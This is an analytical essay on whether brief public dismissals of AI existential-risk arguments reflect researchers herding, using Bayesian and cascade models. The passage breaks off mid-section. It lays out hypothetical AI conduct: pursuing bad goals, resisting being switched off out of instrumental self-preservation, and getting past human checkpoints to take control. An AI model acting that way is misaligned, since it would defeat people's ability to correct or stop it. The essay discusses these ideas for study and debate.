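# Do shallow rebuttals of AI catastrophe arguments show that researchers were herding?

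## The core arguments, the shallow rebuttals and the inference to herding

The case for AI catastrophe is a set of arguments that AI systems much more capable than people could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good raised versions of the worry in the mid-twentieth century, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Many machine learning researchers have rejected it in public, often in a sentence or two. Some researchers who share the worry have found that many of these replies don't address the arguments' main steps, and have inferred that the people who gave them dismissed the case because their colleagues did.

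Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew roughly this inference in 2019 about a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford. The report said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, but Russell found no argument in it for that claim. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to unite against perceived attacks on AI. The machine learning researcher David Krueger reached a similar view. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), he recalls that he knew the arguments before 2012 but supposed that researchers "must have good reasons not to be worried". Ten years in the field persuaded him that "the main reasons are actually cultural and historical".

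Whether researchers herded is a separate question from whether AI catastrophe is likely, because people can copy a true belief from one another as easily as a false one.

### The core arguments

To say that a reply misses the argument's steps, one needs the steps. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote a compact outline of what she took to be the basic case ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The core arguments, as Grace (2022) gives them in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, are these:

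1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it from humans.

Grace gives three reasons to expect goal-directed AI systems. They are economically valuable, since an owner can give them an objective and leave the strategy to them. Training may also produce them unintentionally. Finally, according to "coherence arguments", a system with conflicting preferences does worse by its own standards, so a somewhat goal-directed system faces pressure to become more goal-directed.

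The reasons for expecting bad goals are mostly that good ones are hard to find and hard to give to a machine. Nobody knows how to make a machine pursue human goals, and goals that are merely close to human ones may not be good enough. This is because of instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, and so come into conflict with anyone else who needs them. Bad goals are easy to find and can be useful for a while. Grace's example is a system told only to maximise a company's revenue, which might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in openly harmful ways. Even if people settled on an acceptable goal, they would have no reliable way to give a system that goal and no other.

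The argument that AI systems could take control needs only one of two accounts to be right. The systems could take control quickly, through new technology, clever strategy or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources more effectively than people do.

The case can be broken down in other ways. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists a version of it, called "competent non-aligned agents", alongside nine other arguments. But the three-step version is close to the one most critics encountered, and it lets readers see exactly where they could object.

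Grace objects to all three steps herself, and her objections are a useful example of engaging with the argument. Against goal-directedness, she describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that reliably bring about some result in familiar conditions without searching for strange new ways to do it, and suggests that businesses might prefer them. Against bad goals, she points to image generators, which learn faces from examples without leaving out the nose. Software that learns values from examples might make similarly small errors, rather than leave out a whole component of human values, which people who argue that value is fragile say would ruin the result. Her objection to the control step is that a machine somewhat smarter than one person is still a long way from outdoing a society. She notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and that John von Neumann's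 arrival did not drastically shorten it.

Within two months, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace's counterarguments point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued, among other things, that AI values could differ from human values by more than people commonly acknowledge. Both sides knew which step of the argument they were disputing.

### Three short replies and a test

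A shallow rebuttal is a reply whose author rejects the conclusion of the core arguments without denying any of their three steps or giving a reason against one. A reply is shallow if supposing it true makes none of the steps less probable. Neither length nor correctness matters. Someone who replies that "trained networks don't pursue goals" denies a step in five words, and a bad reason against a step is still a reason against it.

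The best-known candidate for a shallow rebuttal comes from Andrew Ng, who taught at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence today to worrying about overpopulation on Mars: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Even if he is right that superhuman AI is very far off, that changes none of Grace's steps, which all begin with "if". In particular, it has no bearing on whether such systems would have bad goals once they existed.

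There is a charitable reading, and it is strong in Ng's case. He went on to say that nearly all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs labelled data, and that he saw no "realistic path" from there to a threat. That gave him a reason at the time to doubt that known methods lead to very capable, goal-pursuing systems at all, and the core arguments start from such systems. The reason is weaker now, because large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text.

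It is also not clear that Ng was rejecting the argument. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years and said it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference in San Francisco he didn't object to committees studying the matter but didn't want to sit on one. So he disagrees largely about priorities. Russell responds that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He adds that the Mars comparison is misleading because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas the field is spending heavily on more capable AI.

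According to Russell, "we can turn it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a version of it at a press event in Paris in June 2023, saying that AI would still run "on a data center somewhere with an off switch" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The existence of a switch doesn't by itself answer the control step, which is about whether the machine could prevail over people who want to use the switch. A machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to stop them, since it will fail at the objective if it's off. Russell compares the response to saying that we can beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

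But LeCun went on to say that if people realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it", and he compared the demand for safety guarantees to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets didn't exist yet, and engineers later made them very reliable. On this reading, he is claiming that people will find and fix the faults while the machines are still too weak to resist, which is a reason to doubt both the bad-goals step and the control step.

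Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this line of thought as a "checkpoints" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. Each step is an opportunity to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists would help much, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, and worried researchers already rely on them when they call for a pause. People still disagree about which checkpoints matter and, arguably, about whether anyone would act on them in time.

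Machine learning researchers have also made this argument at length. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie answer the control step directly, with an argument that may be wrong but isn't shallow. They argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and would therefore want to keep them alive.

The third reply is that the threat is science fiction. Saba's *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, published on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, called the existential threat of AI "science fiction, and bad science fiction for that matter". As a remark about genre, this fails the test outright. Novelists wrote about submarines before navies had good ones, and whether training will produce goal-directed systems doesn't depend on who has written stories about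 them. Saba then says the threat is "not based on anything we know about science, logic", which allows a more charitable reading. If he means that no known mechanism would give a machine aims of its own, he is denying the goal-directedness step. He would then need to answer Grace's reasons for it, starting with the commercial one.

The test applies to replies, and it would be a mistake to apply it to people. Russell quotes LeCun elsewhere as saying that AIs have no reason to develop self-preservation instincts unless someone builds them in. That is a flat denial of instrumental convergence, and Russell treats it as one and argues back. The same man has given a reply that fails the test when clipped to one sentence and another that passes it easily. (He hasn't softened, either: in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he still calls extinction fears wrong and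 "extremely destructive".)

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects a broader range of objections and sorts them into six categories: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. Ng's comparison belongs with the priorities objections, under "Too Far", and the off switch with the technical ones. "Science fiction" has no entry, though Yampolskiy quotes many similar phrases, such as "Terminator-like fantasies", in a list of insults near the start. He sorts by subject, so his categories don't separate objections that dispute a step in the argument from those that don't. The technical group, for example, includes both "AI Can't be Conscious", which disputes no step, and the claim that drives for self-preservation have to be programmed in, which does dispute one. One of the biased objections is that most AI researchers aren't worried. People who give that reason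 are citing the majority's opinion, though they may have reached their own view some other way.

Yampolskiy is a partisan who compares skeptics to climate change deniers, and he doesn't measure how common each objection is. Yoshua Bengio, another of the 2018 Turing laureates and a prominent advocate of caution, comes closer to a claim about frequency. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that many of the "no worry" arguments he has met are intuitions of people who feel certain but offer "no convincing chain of reasoning". He formed that impression in debates he took part in. Shallow replies are probably common, but this evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on them.

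### Herding and four rivals

Herding means adopting or voicing a view because others hold it, rather than because of one's own assessment. This includes repeating the field's line in public while privately doubting it. Economists have formal models in which perfectly rational people can herd. Krueger, who is on the worried side, offers a small example. Before 2012, he knew the arguments but set them aside because he assumed somebody else had checked them.

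Four other causes would also produce shallow replies. One is low prior plausibility, meaning that researchers found the claim so improbable before examining its arguments that refuting the steps seemed pointless. Another is limited time, which forces people into screening, or using quick cues to decide whether a claim deserves study. A disciplinary norm against speculation would make researchers reluctant to argue in detail about machines that nobody can yet test. Finally, adversarial public debate would favour quick, quotable lines over careful ones, a familiar pressure in exchanges such as the one in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* over an expert survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni.

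More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. A busy researcher who relies on colleagues' opinions to save time is also herding. Different explanations can also apply to different people. One critic may have been incredulous, another busy, and a third performing for an audience. So there may be no single answer for the whole field to whether researchers were herding.

### What a shallow rebuttal is evidence for

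The step from "these replies are shallow" to "these people were herding" is an inference from an observation to its cause, and Bayes' rule shows how far it can go. For an explanation H and an observation E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E),

where P(E) is the overall probability of the observation, averaged over all the explanations and weighted by how probable each was beforehand. What matters in comparing two explanations is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is under one than under the other. Shallow rebuttals could be very probable under herding and still be poor evidence for it, if they are just as probable under everything else.

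The numbers below are invented. The arithmetic requires explanations that exclude one another, so each row of the table is a possible main reason for one reply picked at random. The first calculation gives each of the five explanations above a 20% chance. The second adds a sixth, that experts studied the case carefully and rejected it, and gives each a 16.7% chance.

| Main reason behind the reply | Chance that the reply is shallow | Probability afterwards, five explanations | Probability afterwards, six explanations |
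|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 80% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Low prior plausibility | 60% | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| Limited time | 80% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Norm against speculation | 70% | 19.4% | 18.4% |
| Public debate | 70% | 19.4% | 18.4% |
| Studied the case and rejected it | 20% | – | 5.3% |

With five explanations, the overall chance of a shallow reply is 72%. Herding contributes 16 percentage points of that (20% × 80%), and 16 ÷ 72 is about 22%. A shallow reply therefore raises the probability of herding only slightly, from 20% to 22%.

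More shallow replies wouldn't show that researchers were herding. If one main reason lay behind every reply, and a hundred independent replies all turned out to be shallow, herding would become a much more likely explanation than low prior plausibility. But limited time would become more likely by the same amount as herding, and neither could exceed 50%. Distinguishing between those two requires evidence that is more likely under one than the other, such as what researchers say in private or how their views change after they read the arguments.

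The 80% for limited time may be too high, since busy people may more often say nothing. But a single shallow reply would raise the probability of herding from 20% to 50% only if such replies were four times as likely under herding as under the average rival explanation. It's hard to see why incredulous or overworked researchers would give shallow replies so rarely.

Shallow rebuttals lower the probability that experts studied the case and rejected it from 16.7% to 5.3%, as the last row shows. A much more trusting reader, who started with 50% on careful study and 10% on each of the other five explanations, would end at about 22% on careful study. That reader's probability of herding would rise from 10% to 17%, but only because the probability lost by careful study is spread across the other explanations. Shallow rebuttals are therefore evidence against Krueger's old assumption that researchers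 must have good reasons, but they provide very little evidence about which of the other explanations should replace it.

Even that result depends on the 20% figure, and there is reason to think 20% is too low, because people who have studied a question still give one-line answers when a journalist asks for one. In 2009 a panel convened by the main American AI association reviewed earlier writing on the idea of an intelligence explosion. The summary that Yampolskiy quotes reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, but gives no reason for doubting any step of the argument. A reader who saw only that passage would consider it shallow despite the panel's review.

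Selection weakens the evidence further. The famous replies are the ones that editors printed and critics repeated, and both favor striking lines. Russell presents his worst examples, including the reply that calculators never took over the world, as a few of the dozens he had read or heard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each researcher makes five independent remarks on the subject and only the shallowest circulates. A researcher who has studied the case carefully, and whose remarks are shallow 20% of the time, then has a 67% chance of being known for a shallow remark. For a herding researcher, the chance is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5.

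Scholarly papers provide some check on this, since they give researchers room to address the steps of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues report that criticism of the existential risk case appears mostly in media and opinion pieces, and that hardly any publications develop it systematically. If many experts had worked through the case and found a flaw, we would expect more of them to have written it up, but only weakly, because researchers seldom write papers about ideas they consider a waste of time.

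The op-eds also don't show what the field as a whole believed. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a survey in which AI scientists divided their probability among five possible outcomes of human-level machine intelligence. On average, they gave 40% to "on balance good", the most of any outcome, and 8% to "existential catastrophe". That 8% is too high for a field that unanimously thought the idea preposterous, though a few very worried respondents could have produced it while many others put the figure near zero.

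## The case for herding

Most people who say that AI researchers herded mainly blame embarrassment, and don't accuse them of studying the case for catastrophe and hiding what they found. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to press that case, argued in 2017 that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Grace (2021), in a long reply, takes him to mean that no future development will make the danger so plain that everyone knows it's acceptable to be alarmed, and knows that everyone else knows it. On this view, researchers who notice worrying signs will stay calm because their colleagues look calm. They will describe their hesitation as uncertainty about the danger, when much of it is reluctance to look foolish.

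In a related version, a machine learning researcher reads the arguments and becomes worried, but says nothing at work because talk of AGI sounds weird and colleagues may hear it as an attack on the field. The next researcher to become worried then doesn't know that anyone else is. People who tell this story often think that salaries are a small part of it, since researchers could discuss AGI far more than they do without coming close to losing a job. The larger obstacle is that big claims about AI's future make researchers' work sound important but also make the researchers sound like science fiction fans, so it is easier to dismiss the subject briefly.

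These accounts mix different reasons for going along with colleagues. A researcher might treat her colleagues' verdicts as evidence, fear for her standing if she disagrees, or misread what they privately think. Any of these could lead her to give a journalist a one-line reply, but what she believes while giving it would depend on the reason.

### Information cascades

Herding can also happen without embarrassment, through an information cascade, in which each person rationally copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) illustrates this with academic publishing. A referee reads a paper and rejects it. A referee at a second journal hears about the rejection and, knowing that her own judgment is imperfect, leans towards rejecting it too. If she does, a referee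 at a third journal who hears about both rejections gives even less weight to her own reading.

Their basic model applies to AI if we relabel the choices. Researchers decide one after another whether to take the case for catastrophe seriously or dismiss it. The case is either sound or unsound, and everyone starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Each researcher forms a private impression, say from an hour with the arguments, which has a two-in-three chance of being right. Each also sees what all the earlier researchers decided, but not why. Anyone who is still evenly split tosses a coin.

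Suppose the case is sound. The first researcher has only her own impression, so she follows it. The second can infer her impression from her decision. If his impression matches hers, he makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he decides by tossing a coin.

| First impression | Second impression | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 4/9 | Both take the case seriously |
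| Sound | Unsound | 2/9 | Half the time both take it seriously; otherwise they split |
| Unsound | Sound | 2/9 | Half the time both dismiss it; otherwise they split |
| Unsound | Unsound | 1/9 | Both dismiss it |

So both take the case seriously with probability 5/9, both dismiss it with probability 2/9, and they split with probability 2/9.

Now suppose both dismissed it, and a third researcher has the impression that it's sound. Two dismissals have a probability of 5/9 if the case is unsound and 2/9 if it's sound, so they favour "unsound" by 5 to 2. Her own impression favours "sound" by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 4 that the case is unsound, so she dismisses it despite her impression. The fourth researcher knows she would have dismissed it whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her decision and faces the same 5 to 2 odds she did, as does everyone after him. If the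 first two researchers had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

The chance that the sequence ends in the wrong cascade is therefore 2/9 ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. That is barely better than the 33% error rate of a single researcher. A cascade also usually starts early, and the chance that none has begun after ten researchers is about 0.05%. If 101 researchers instead voted on their private impressions without seeing one another's decisions, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The sequence does worse because nearly all of the researchers' private impressions are never shared.

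Cascades are also fragile. Dismissals after the second add no evidence, so the total is still only 5 to 2 against the case, however many researchers join. If someone then publishes evidence that favours the case by 2 to 1, which is as much as one researcher gets from an hour of reading, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next researcher with a favourable impression has reason to act on it. Public evidence slightly stronger than 1.25 to 1 would be enough. This doesn't convert everyone at once, but people start using their own judgment again, and later researchers can learn from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that rests on sanctions or on a taste for fitting in, which gets more robust as more people join. A norm that colleagues enforce by disapproval would be conformity of this more robust kind.

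Who speaks first matters a lot. If the first researcher's judgment is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, all later researchers defer to her regardless of their own impressions, and the field's consensus contains only hers. A better-informed researcher who arrives late can break a cascade, since she has more reason than her predecessors to trust her own reading.

Machine learning fits the model imperfectly, because researchers can tell one another their reasons. When people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, enough contrary evidence eventually changes the group's view. But if researchers mostly exchange one-line verdicts, their situation is close to what the model assumes. Shallow rebuttals may even help create a cascade, whatever caused the first ones, because they pass on a conclusion without anything a colleague could check.

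A researcher inside a cascade sincerely thinks that the case is probably wrong, but her reason is that many able people have rejected it. That reason sounds weak, so if a journalist asks, she may repeat whatever argument those people use. Krueger's early assumption that researchers must have good reasons is close to a textbook example, except that he later checked.

### Being wrong alone

A researcher might instead take arguments for AI catastrophe seriously in private but dismiss them in public. The standard model of this behaviour, reputational herding, comes from the study of investment. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own substantive information because they care about their reputations in the labour market. A manager who makes a bad investment can blame bad luck if everybody else made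 it too, but people will wonder about his ability if he made it alone.

Scharfstein and Stein argued that this kind of herding requires better managers to have more closely correlated information, so that agreeing with others is a sign of talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding arises in the same model without that condition, except in degenerate cases. Their correction makes the idea easier to apply to AI, because it's far from obvious that the best researchers have similar hunches about superintelligence.

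An example with invented numbers shows how much opinion this could hide. Suppose a researcher who endorses the case loses 10 points of standing if it turns out to be wrong and gains 4 if it turns out to be right. If she goes along with the dismissal, she loses 1 point when the dismissal is wrong, since everyone else made the same mistake, and nothing when it's right. If she thinks the case has probability *q* of being right, endorsing it has an expected value of 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*), and going along has an expected value of −*q*. Endorsing is better for her standing only if *q* is above two-thirds, so a researcher who privately gives the case a 60% chance of being right would still dismiss it in public.

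Even the 4-point reward may be too high. People who correctly warn of a financial crash can get credit afterwards, but people who correctly predict human extinction would not be alive to receive it. A partial disaster or an alarming experiment could still vindicate worried researchers, but they could expect the penalties for speaking up to come well before any benefit.

The reputational account also gives researchers a reason to keep their replies shallow. Devenow and Welch (1996) note that managers may prefer to "hide in the herd", where nobody can evaluate them individually. A detailed rebuttal of the control step can be judged as one researcher's work, and a colleague could find a mistake in it. Saying "That's science fiction" is much less risky because many others have said the same thing.

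### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's fire alarm comes from a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled out questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent. According to a Macmillan textbook, 75% of those who were alone reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their forms. Other participants sat in groups of three with no confederates. In a passage that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky says that five of these eight groups never reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

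If the three people in each genuine group had acted independently, and each had been as likely to act as a person alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is large.

Yudkowsky reads this as pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt a view but wrongly think that most others hold it. Each participant is uneasy but hides it so as not to look panicky, and thinks the others are calm because they are hiding their unease too. Similarly, every researcher in a room could doubt the field's dismissal of catastrophe arguments and conclude that nobody else does. A light remark about robots would then be like going back to the questionnaire. Grace gives a small real example from a foreign city, where she and her colleagues heard a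 very loud bang. They looked around, joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and discreetly looked into it on her phone.

The participants' later explanations complicate this. Those who hadn't reported the smoke told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. They thought it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room. They may have been unwilling to admit to fear, but if they were telling the truth, the presence of others changed what they believed, and a secret ballot would have revealed little of the private alarm that pluralistic ignorance requires.

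Embarrassment may not be the whole explanation either. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a page from a group that promotes open and reproducible research, lists social inhibition alongside diffusion of responsibility, in which people in groups assume that someone else will act. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, participants heard what sounded like a person having a seizure in another room. Only 31% of those who believed that four others were listening tried to help before it ended, even though, as Grace points out, the other listeners couldn't see what they did. A researcher who leaves the question of catastrophe to a safety team is behaving like those participants, and may never have copied anyone's opinion.

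### From a copied view to a bad reason

In the economic models of herding, people choose whether to adopt something or whether to invest, and they never have to give reasons. These models can explain why a thousand researchers might dismiss the case for catastrophe together, but they don't predict whether those researchers' replies would fail to address the steps of the argument. To get from herding to shallow rebuttals, we need the extra premise that people who copy a view have few reasons of their own to state.

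Herding could plausibly produce shallow replies, since people copy to avoid the work. But people can copy reasons along with a verdict. If the first prominent researcher to reject the case had carefully argued against the goal-directedness step, thousands of followers could have repeated that argument without checking it, and their replies would count as engaging with the core arguments. Physics students recite good arguments for things they've never verified. Herding makes replies shallow only if the original was shallow or if the reasons get lost as the verdict spreads. Some loss seems likely in this field, because a comparison with overpopulation on Mars is much easier to remember than an account of supervised learning.

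The smoke experiment fits the premise poorly. The participants who stayed in their seats had plenty of reasons, mostly bad ones, but the reasons weren't shallow in the relevant sense. Someone who says "it's steam" is denying that there is smoke, which is a step in the argument for leaving. If researchers under social pressure behaved the same way, we'd expect a wide variety of poor objections to particular steps, such as that machines won't want anything or that intelligence brings kindness, at least as often as replies that address no step.

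If herding produces a shallow reply 60% of the time, instead of the 80% in the earlier five-way calculation, and nothing else changes, then seeing one lowers the probability of herding from 20% to about 18%. These numbers are still invented, and we can't tell from one experiment with smoke which rate is closer to the truth. But the inference to herding depends heavily on the assumed rate, which needs its own defence.

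### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that social pressure distorts how people respond to risk, but she disputes that people sit paralysed until an alarm frees them to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was sounding. She also doubts that fire alarms work mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. They wake people, make an unbearable noise, and, in a dormitory, mean that someone in authority will object if you stay.

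Grace thinks people usually respond to ambiguous danger by escalating a little at a time. Someone asks whether anyone else smells something, another person says yes, and a third goes to look. Concern falls if the group laughs it off and rises if someone takes it seriously. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. In one of her examples, a few people worried about some recombinant DNA experiments, and concern grew, despite opposition from other scientists, until the Asilomar conference. One ally can make a large difference. Grace describes footage of an Asch conformity experiment, in which actors give an obviously wrong answer before the subject speaks. When one actor gives the right answer, the subject gives it too and is noticeably friendly to him.

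If Grace is right, herding would lead AI researchers to take the case seriously only gradually and later than they should, with each prominent defector making it easier for the next. This is a more believable account of how scientists come to share a worry than the fire alarm is, though Grace suspects that for AI, the moment when people act together will come too late.

Grace also asks whether the groups were making a mistake. There was no fire in the waiting room, so the people who sat still were strictly speaking correct. Three people who are each unsure about some smoke have more information between them than one person does, and perhaps people alone are too easily alarmed. She finds the result with the actors especially unsurprising. Someone surrounded by people who claim to have thought about AGI and found it harmless would probably not make it a priority, and Grace thinks that this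 "seems fine". This is a good reply to anyone who treats all deference as a failure of reasoning, but it is weaker if the colleagues haven't thought about AGI either, as in a cascade.

Finally, Grace doubts that fear has much to do with it. She would find it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or to leave a quiet room because hundred-dollar bills were falling outside. In these cases, people hold back because standing out is uncomfortable. She still guesses that the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger than the pressure to show it, but which is stronger depends on the people around.

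### Worried people can herd too

People who accept the risk also feel pressure not to stand out. Grace observes that once a group forms around a concern, members can expect support from their own side for voicing it, and they mostly shrug off mockery from the other side. In such a group, seeming too relaxed becomes embarrassing. A student whose friends all fear AI catastrophe may believe the conclusion because they do, or because Stephen Hawking said that AI was a problem, without ever having worked through the three steps of the argument. If someone asked her why, she might say that a lot of experts are worried. Like a shallow rebuttal, that answer doesn't address any of those steps.

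If shallow rejection is a sign of herding, shallow acceptance ought to be one too. This is a good objection to anyone who applies the test to only one side, but it doesn't show that those who dismissed the arguments thought for themselves, because both sides may have been copying.

At least in the early years, herding explains dismissal of the case for AI catastrophe more easily than it explains worry. Someone who took up the case when nearly all of her colleagues dismissed it can't have been copying them, and if worrying was risky, she probably had some reason for accepting the risk. But people choose whom to copy, and a student who disagrees with everyone in the laboratory can still be conforming to her friends. Joining in also becomes less risky as concern about AI becomes more respectable.

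### What herding predicts

The different kinds of herding lead to different predictions, some of which conflict.

| | What researchers think in private | What studying the arguments does | What could change public views quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | What they say in public, with less confidence | Gives them evidence of their own to act on | A modest piece of public evidence |
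| Reputational herding | More worry than they express | Changes private views before public ones | Respected colleagues speaking up |
| Pluralistic ignorance | More worry than they express or expect of others | Little, unless they also learn what others think | News of what colleagues privately think |

A gap between private and public opinion would therefore be evidence for two of these mechanisms and not for cascades. In a cascade, some researchers should dismiss the case with little confidence. In the worked example, a researcher who dismisses it against her own impression is only 56% confident that it's unsound, while one whose impression agrees with the crowd is 83% confident. Everyone would dismiss the case in a confidential yes-or-no poll, so researchers would have to give probabilities to reveal this difference. A more specific sign of pluralistic ignorance would be that researchers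 underestimate how worried their colleagues are.

If researchers were herding, studying the arguments should make their opinions less dependent on their colleagues' and give them better reasons for whatever they end up believing. It won't necessarily make them worried, because the view they copied may have been correct. A researcher who reads the core arguments carefully and comes back with a strong objection to the bad-goals step is no longer herding.

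The clearest difference between a cascade and careful independent judgment is that a cascade can reverse suddenly. A minor piece of news could change many researchers' minds at once in a cascade, but it shouldn't if each of them had examined the case and rejected it. Reputational herding can also end quickly once enough respected people have spoken up, whereas Grace's model of slow escalation predicts a more gradual shift. This is partly why the events of 2023 are interesting.

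Herding also changes how much weight outsiders should give to expert dismissal. In the cascade model with even starting odds, if ten researchers dismissed the case independently, each with an impression that was right two times in three, the odds that it is unsound would be 1,024 to 1. If the same ten had decided in sequence while watching one another, the odds would be 5 to 2. Someone who discovered that the field had been in a cascade should therefore still think the case is probably unsound, but with about 71% confidence instead of near-certainty. Under reputational herding, with the invented numbers above, a dismissal shows only that the researcher thinks the case is less than two-thirds likely to be right.

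## The case for low prior plausibility and limited time

A researcher who had never discussed AI catastrophe with a colleague could still dismiss the case for it in one sentence. She might find the conclusion so improbable that an argument of this kind could hardly change her mind, or she might have better uses for the ten hours a careful reading would take. Either can be reasonable, and neither requires her to copy anyone. Researchers with similar training and similarly little time would give similar replies, so similar replies aren't by themselves evidence of herding.

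### Why the conclusion might seem improbable

Researchers have predicted human-level AI too early since the field began, and the disappointments helped cause the funding slumps known as AI winters. People have also predicted disaster from other technologies. In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, Krueger gives eight quick cues that count against the case at first glance, including the poor record of "alarmist naysayers and doomsday prophets".

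Early predictions of human-level AI are a reason to distrust anyone's dates, but like Ng's comparison with Mars, they don't rebut any step of the argument. The doomsayers' record is more relevant, but it can't justify a very low probability on its own. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never yet happened, gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* failures. After fifty failed prophecies of technological doom, the fifty-first would still have about a 2% chance of being right, and it would take 998 failures to lower that to one in a thousand. The record is also biased, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it.

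The more premises an argument has, the more easily multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. Suppose a researcher skims the case and counts ten things that all have to be true. If she gives each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the product is 1 in 1,024. But people can divide the same case into different numbers of premises. Grace's outline has three steps, plus the assumption that people build superhuman systems at all. To reach one in a thousand from those four, the researcher would have to give each about an 18% chance. If she kept her ten premises but thought each 80% likely, the product would be about 11%.

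A commenter on *Against AI as an existential risk* objects to the whole method because anyone can split any prediction into as many pieces as they like. "It will rain tomorrow" can be split into rain on my house, on the house next door, and on the one across the street, which makes it seem unlikely, but "it won't rain tomorrow" can be split in the same way. The commenter adds that people making such lists tend to include things the conclusion doesn't need, such as the current style of neural network remaining dominant. Grace's control step is open to this kind of mistake. A careless reader who listed a fast takeover and a slow one as separate premises would lower the probability, when a second route should raise it.

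The third ground is the distance between existing systems and human ability, which machine learning researchers understand better than most of their critics. The researcher in Krueger's list says the systems she trains are "dumb as doorknobs", and asks how they will outwit her within a few years. Bengio, now among the most worried, long believed human-level AI was far off. But this ground goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Richards and colleagues could still describe the best models as easily fooled and prone to failures of causal reasoning, and even then they assumed for the sake of argument that progress would remove those faults.

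Their essay in the magazine *Noema* is a good statement of the low-prior view by people who work in the field. They call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", though not an impossible one. Part of their case disputes the idea that smarter species naturally wipe out less smart ones. They know of no example apart from humans, and they note that plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere. One species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and they see AI doing none of these at present.

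This is a fair reason not to treat extinction as the usual result of a gap in intelligence, but it is less reassuring because the one exception is also the one species that became far better than the rest at planning and technology. Richards and colleagues also say that the unknowns grow exponentially the further ahead one forecasts, and they conclude that planning around such forecasts is impractical. If the future is that hard to foresee, the essay's "extremely unlikely" is hard to justify as well.

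A low prior would explain the shallow replies of researchers who share the essay's verdict and don't bother to write out the reasons.

### How far one argument can move a low prior

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds. The odds that a conclusion is true after hearing an argument for it are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of meeting such a persuasive argument if the conclusion is true, divided by the chance of meeting one if it is false.

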